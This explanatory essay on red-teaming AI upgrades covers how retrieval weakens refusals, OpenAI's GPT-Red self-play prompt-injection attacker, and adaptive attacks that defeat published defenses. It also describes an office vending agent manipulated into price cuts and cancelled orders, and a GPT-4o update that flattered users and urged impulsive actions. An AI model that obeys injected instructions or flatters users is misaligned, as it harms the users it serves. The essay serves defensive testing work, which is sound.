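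Harmful answers that don't involve personal data are even less likely to trigger a review. If a company connects a chatbot to Wikipedia and the chatbot starts telling more people how to commit fraud, the harm may be spread over many small cases, and no outsider has stolen anything. None of the three company frameworks, the EU code or SB 53 clearly requires the company to compare the chatbot's refusals with and without Wikipedia.

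## Whether every capability gain should be red-teamed

A company can compare its chatbot's refusals with and without access to Wikipedia even if no rule requires it, and some writers on testing want such checks to be routine. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends continuous red teaming, since a system that passes before launch may fail after a model upgrade. *AI Assurance* (2026) calls for a new evaluation whenever the model or prompt changes, because even small changes in wording can alter a model's behavior.

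The argument for routine testing has four premises:

1. An upgrade can change how safe a system is.
2. Tests of the old system do not reveal the change.
3. New tests can find it.
4. Finding it before release costs less than finding it afterward.

The first premise, that upgrades can weaken refusals, is the easiest to accept, since retrieval and fine-tuning have both done so in matched comparisons. But nobody knows how often upgrades have this effect. If one upgrade in a thousand raised misuse risk, testing all thousand thoroughly would probably be a poor use of money.

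### Old tests on an upgraded system

An and colleagues tested whether attacks developed on a model without retrieval still work after retrieval is added. They used automated methods that keep adjusting a prompt until the model answers a harmful question. They tuned these prompts on two models without retrieval, using 50 harmful questions for each model, and then tried them on the same models with documents. Most of the prompts failed. They also tuned new prompts with retrieval switched on, but those became less effective when the documents changed. In a real product, the documents change whenever the collection or the user's question does.

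Most of the old jailbreak prompts no longer work once a model has retrieval, so jailbreak results from before the change would overstate the danger. The earlier refusal results would understate it, because 8 of the 11 models in the main experiment gave markedly more unsafe answers to direct questions once they had documents. A developer who reran only the jailbreaks would conclude that retrieval had made the model safer.

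The jailbreak experiment was small, and its prompts depended on exact wording. A jailbreak that a person writes around a story or a false identity might be more likely to keep working after the change.

The direct questions, however, worked equally well as a test before and after the upgrade, so a developer who asked them again with retrieval on would have found the problem. Old results go out of date, but some of the old questions are still useful and take little effort to ask again.

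Other upgrades need tests that did not exist before. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe a model that took both pictures and text. It usually refused when Microsoft's testers typed a request for illegal content, but it often complied when they put the instructions on an image. Repeating every text test would not have revealed this. *When Search Goes Wrong* similarly argues that most red-teaming methods are for standalone models and ignore the risks of web search.

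Old tests can also become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have "already saturated" the commonly used robustness evaluations, meaning they score close to the maximum. An upgrade might make a model more vulnerable to harder attacks without lowering its score on an easy test.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models, mainly with prompt injections. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, the research paper, describe the training method as self-play, in which an attacker and several defenders improve by competing with each other. A typical round has four steps:

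1. The defender gets an ordinary task, such as searching company files. The attacker gets a harmful goal, such as making the defender send out simulated private data.
2. The attacker edits something that an outsider could plausibly control, such as one web page or email. It can try out drafts on the defender and revise them.
3. The defender carries out its task with the attacker's final text in its input.
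4. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the task.

The last condition matters because a defender that did nothing would be perfectly safe. As the defenders get better, the attacker has to find new methods. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks, so the researchers added more defenders with different weaknesses.

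OpenAI repeated the public prompt injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues analyzed, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people. Part of its advantage came from practice. GPT-5.5, the model GPT-Red started from, did only about as well as people when it had to write a single attack, but much better when it could test drafts first.

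GPT-Red also attacked a working product, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. It also got the agent to cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, with these results:

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
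| All of GPT-Red's direct injections, typed into the chat | Failed on 0.05% |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | Resisted 95.9%, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| GPT-Red's attacks in the competition scenarios | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| Strong attacks and scenarios left out of training | Resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |

The last row is the best guide to how the model would handle something new. The 0.05% figure averages over all of GPT-Red's direct attempts, including weak ones, while the tests in the last row were deliberately hard. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability and no increase in needless refusals, so the model did not become safer just by doing less.

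These results are good evidence that new tests can find weaknesses that people and older tests miss. They are weaker evidence about individual upgrades, because OpenAI compared whole models rather than one model with and without a feature. GPT-Red has also had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find kinds of attack that it misses, and they call robustness "far from solved".

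OpenAI built the attacker, trained the defender on that attacker's attacks and designed most of the tests, so it was largely evaluating its own work. One partial check used attacks that people had written for the competition. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, but those people had targeted older models and could not adapt their attacks to GPT-5.6.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) argues that what companies mean by red teaming is often unclear, and that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". A company could answer part of this criticism by publishing what it tested, how hard the testers tried and what they found. Outside testers also help. For example, the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks in ChatGPT agent.

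### What testers miss

A more serious objection is that attackers may find a way through defenses that testers could not break. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, examined 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

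Two of the defenses try to keep the model focused on its user, one by marking off the trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Standard attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search for better attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. More than 500 people also attacked the defenses in a contest, and they succeeded in every scenario.

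Nasr and colleagues tested each defense by itself and assumed attackers with plenty of computing power, so their results don't show that a product with several layers of protection would fail as often. They do show that blocking most attacks on a fixed list is little evidence that a defense will stop a determined attacker. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a study by other researchers with similar results, in which adaptive attacks got past all eight defenses tested.

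Even without adaptive attackers, a clean result leaves some doubt. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time and a tester makes 300 independent attempts. The chance that all of them fail is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

If 300 red-team attacks all fail, a developer can be fairly confident that the attack success rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero. For an assistant that reads millions of emails, even a rate well below 1% could be serious.

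Red teaming is better at showing that a flaw exists than at showing that none does. This is less of a problem when a developer runs matched tests with the upgrade on and off to see whether attacks succeed more often with it on. Even if both measured success rates are too low, the difference between them can be informative, as long as the attackers get the same time with each version and adapt to each separately. Otherwise, the developer could repeat the mistake of testing a retrieval system with prompts tuned for a plain model.

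### The cost of finding a flaw late

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) studied 171 software projects and found no evidence that faults consistently take much more effort to fix in later phases, although many programmers believe they do. The argument for early testing therefore can't rely on easier repairs alone.

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model began to flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

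The repair was quick, but the update had already reached ChatGPT's users. The main drawback of finding a flaw late is harm to users, which Menzies and colleagues did not measure. That harm can last much longer than a few days. Microsoft took about eight months to patch the CoSnitch flaw, and a developer who lets people download a model can't withdraw the copies at all.

OpenAI's release of an overly flattering version of GPT-4o shows how a review can fail, although it was not a case of misuse because nobody had attacked the model. The standard tests looked good, and most users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for flattery, and it reserved red teaming for frontier models and risky new products. More testing would have helped only if someone had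 measured flattery or acted on the testers' concerns.

Testing before release takes time and computing power. OpenAI says that human red teaming takes a long time to design and run. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that Microsoft had too many products for fully manual testing to be practical. Automation helps, but OpenAI's GPT-Red took about as much computing power as a comparable stage in training the company's recent production models. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private so that attackers can't use it, but this also keeps it from smaller developers. They can use simpler public tools, such as PyRIT, which Microsoft's team built.

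Delaying an improvement for testing can also hurt users. In the earlier invented example, retrieval prevented 49,950 factual errors per million requests and added 89 unsafe answers. If that chatbot received a million requests a day, a week of extra testing would leave users with about 350,000 errors that retrieval would have prevented. It would also avoid about 620 unsafe answers during that week. If an automated test took only an hour, users would avoid nearly all of those extra errors.

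Developers can save some time by skipping tests for attacks that can't succeed. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of harmful requests written in a code that a small model can't read. An upgrade can make such a test necessary, though, because a larger model may understand the code.

### Ten features and 1,024 combinations

The faults in GPT-4o seem to have come from a combination of changes, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. A developer who wants to avoid this has to test combinations. Ten features that can each be on or off have 1,024 complete set-ups, in addition to the 45 pairs and 120 triples counted earlier.

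Software engineers have a partial solution. Kuhn, Simos and Kacker (2019) point out in *Combinatorial Methods for Testing and Analysis of Critical Software and Security Systems* that a single test covers many combinations at once. Ten features form 120 triples, and each triple has eight possible settings, from all off to all on, so there are 120 × 8 = 960 settings to cover. Each test sets all ten features, so it covers one setting of every triple, or 120 in total. Full coverage therefore takes at least 960 ÷ 120 = 8 tests, and a well-chosen set of 13 achieves it.

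Testing small combinations of settings works for ordinary software because most faults involve few settings. In 15 years of medical device recalls, a single factor caused 65% of the software faults, and one or two factors caused 96%. Kuhn and colleagues had seen no failure that needed more than six factors. The October 2025 leak of old Claude chats needed three features (code execution, network access and chat memory), so a test plan that covered every set of three features would have included it.

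The savings are likely to be smaller for AI systems. A fault in ordinary software usually appears every time the program runs with the same settings, but a model may follow a hidden instruction only occasionally, so each of the 13 set-ups needs many attempts. Testers could also include the vulnerable combination and still miss the problem because they didn't try the right attack on it.

Rare combinations can matter more when someone is searching for them. Kuhn and colleagues describe a simulated computer network in which 14 of about 31 million set-ups could make it lock up. An engineer was unlikely to choose one by accident, but Kuhn and colleagues considered an attacker much more likely to find one.

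### Limiting what a system can do

If testers will always miss something, a developer might do better to limit the damage. Anthropic came to this view about one attack on Claude Code. A sandbox with no way to send data out protects users even against attacks that no red team has thought to try.

This argument is strong for agents that handle private data, but limits on access don't fix weaker refusals. A chatbot with access to Wikipedia needs no special permissions to tell someone how to commit fraud, because the harm is in the answer itself. Limits also remove useful functions, and they can contain mistakes. Outside researchers tested Microsoft's list of approved image sites and Anthropic's list of approved addresses and found that both let data through.

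Developers need both security testing and limits on what models can access and execute. After one of its models targeted Hugging Face, OpenAI made a plan that includes tighter limits on network access, confined code execution and regular automated security tests.

### Four testing policies

How much to spend on a test depends on what it is likely to prevent:

value of a test = chance that the upgrade adds a risk × chance that the test finds it × harm prevented

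Suppose a small change has a 2% chance of adding a risk, a test would find that risk half the time, and finding it would prevent $1 million of harm. The test is then worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $1 million = $10,000. That justifies a $500 automated test but not a $100,000 exercise with experts. If the upgrade instead lets strangers' emails reach an assistant with access to company files, the chance might be 30% and the harm $5 million, and the same test would be worth $750,000. These figures are invented, and a developer would have to guess the real ones.

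The harm can grow even if attacks don't become more likely to succeed. OpenAI observes in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that a browser agent becomes a more valuable target as it helps its user get more done.

The four main policies differ in what they can find:

| Policy | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test every change | Can catch a harmful change that looked minor | Only cheap tests are affordable, and they miss new kinds of attack |
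| Test by trigger | Directs expert time to the likeliest problems | Misses harmful changes that the triggers leave out |
| Test a random sample | Shows how often upgrades add risk | Leaves most changes untested |
| Release in stages, with monitoring and bug bounties | Reveals problems that appear only in real use | Some users are exposed before anyone finds the flaw |

Company frameworks already use something close to testing by trigger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one under which the company repeats a risk assessment when, for instance, "components are significantly modified". But someone has to decide what is significant before seeing any test results. OpenAI expected its GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, and afterward wrote that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. A factual trigger, such as whether the system can now read text from strangers,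 leaves less room for misjudging a change.

Red-teaming a random sample of upgrades would do little to protect users, but it would help estimate how often upgrades add risk. If 20 of 200 upgrades add risk, a sample of 40 would contain about four of them and leave about 16 untested. It would usually narrow the rate to somewhere between 2% and 18%, which is more precise than what anyone knows now.

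A staged release, in which a few users get the upgrade first, catches common problems but often misses rare ones. If a harmful answer occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a trial of 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of producing at least one. An attacker can also wait until everyone has the feature.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, bring in people with different ideas from the company's own testers. Outside researchers found EchoLeak and the leak from Claude's sandbox. But a bounty works only if the company accepts the report, and Anthropic at first ruled the sandbox leak out of scope.

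### A tiered scheme for three upgrades

These policies work better together than separately. A developer could run quick automated tests on every change, including the attacks that worked before, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends. A change would get a more thorough matched comparison if it retrained the model, let in new text, gave access to private data, opened a way to send data out or allowed longer inputs. If that comparison found a problem, or if the possible harm was severe, the developer would bring in experts and outside testers and release the upgrade in stages. The developer would also run the thorough comparison on a random sample of the remaining changes, to check whether these conditions were missing anything.

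The three upgrades below would all trigger the thorough comparison, but each needs a different one:

| Upgrade | Versions to compare | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for factual accuracy | The model before and after training | Refusals, and how useful the harmful answers are |
| A new network permission | The permission off, on, and on with limits | Whether planted secrets get out |
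| A context window twice as long | Inputs at the old limit and at the new one | Unsafe answers, and what the guardrail catches |

For the fine-tune, the developer asks both versions the same harmful questions, directly and with jailbreaks adapted to each. Under the usual statistical assumptions, the developer needs about 760 questions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unsafe answers from 1% to 3%. The developer also includes harmless questions, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would pass. If unsafe answers increase, the developer can train a third version for the same amount on unrelated material to see whether the focus on facts caused the increase or whether any fine-tuning would have.

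Counting refusals would still miss the risk that harmful answers become more accurate. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes red-team exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears, without asking what people could do with it. It adds that reports rarely measure what the same people could do with ordinary tools such as web search. Fully assessing the risk would require an uplift study of the old and new versions. Such a study is slow and expensive, so the developer could first test both versions on harmless questions that need the same skills. If accuracy hardly changes, a study with people is probably unnecessary except for the most dangerous subjects.

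The network permission needs two tests. In one, an engineer skips the model and runs a program that tries to send a fake password to an outside account. If the password arrives, the boundary can leak data no matter how well the model behaves. This test takes little effort and doesn't depend on chance. It would have found the leak from Claude's sandbox if someone had tried a second account's key.

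In the other test, the model does an ordinary task with a document that contains hidden instructions, and the developer counts how often the model leaks the fake password. The developer repeats this with chat memory on or off and a connected mailbox on or off, which makes four set-ups for each version of the permission. The developer also runs some harmless tasks to see how many the limits would block. If a limit blocks every leak and few harmless tasks, the developer should keep it even if the model resisted every attack, because a later attacker may write a better one.

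With the longer context window, the developer has to fill the new space, since a short question will reveal nothing about it. One set of inputs should contain many examples of an assistant misbehaving. In the earlier invented case of a model with extra safety training, 256 examples produced a harmful answer 37% of the time. Doubling them to 512 would raise that to about 49%:

e^(−16 ÷ √512) ≈ 49%

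Other inputs should contain long harmless documents, some about the subject of the harmful request and some unrelated, because the choice of documents strongly affects the results. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that their five models answered between 6% and 26% of harmful questions correctly with no documents and at most 3.2% with random ones. When one of the documents contained the answer, the models answered 41% to 91% correctly. A developer who filled the context window only with unrelated text could easily conclude that longer inputs make a model safer.

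The developer should also give the model harmless tasks at both lengths, to check that a drop in harmful answers isn't just the model failing to follow the question. The developer should run the same inputs, whole and in pieces, through the guardrail classifier, because it may fail at a length that the chat model handles well. If the model was retrained to extend its window, the developer should also rerun the short questions from the automated tests, since the training could have weakened refusals at every length.
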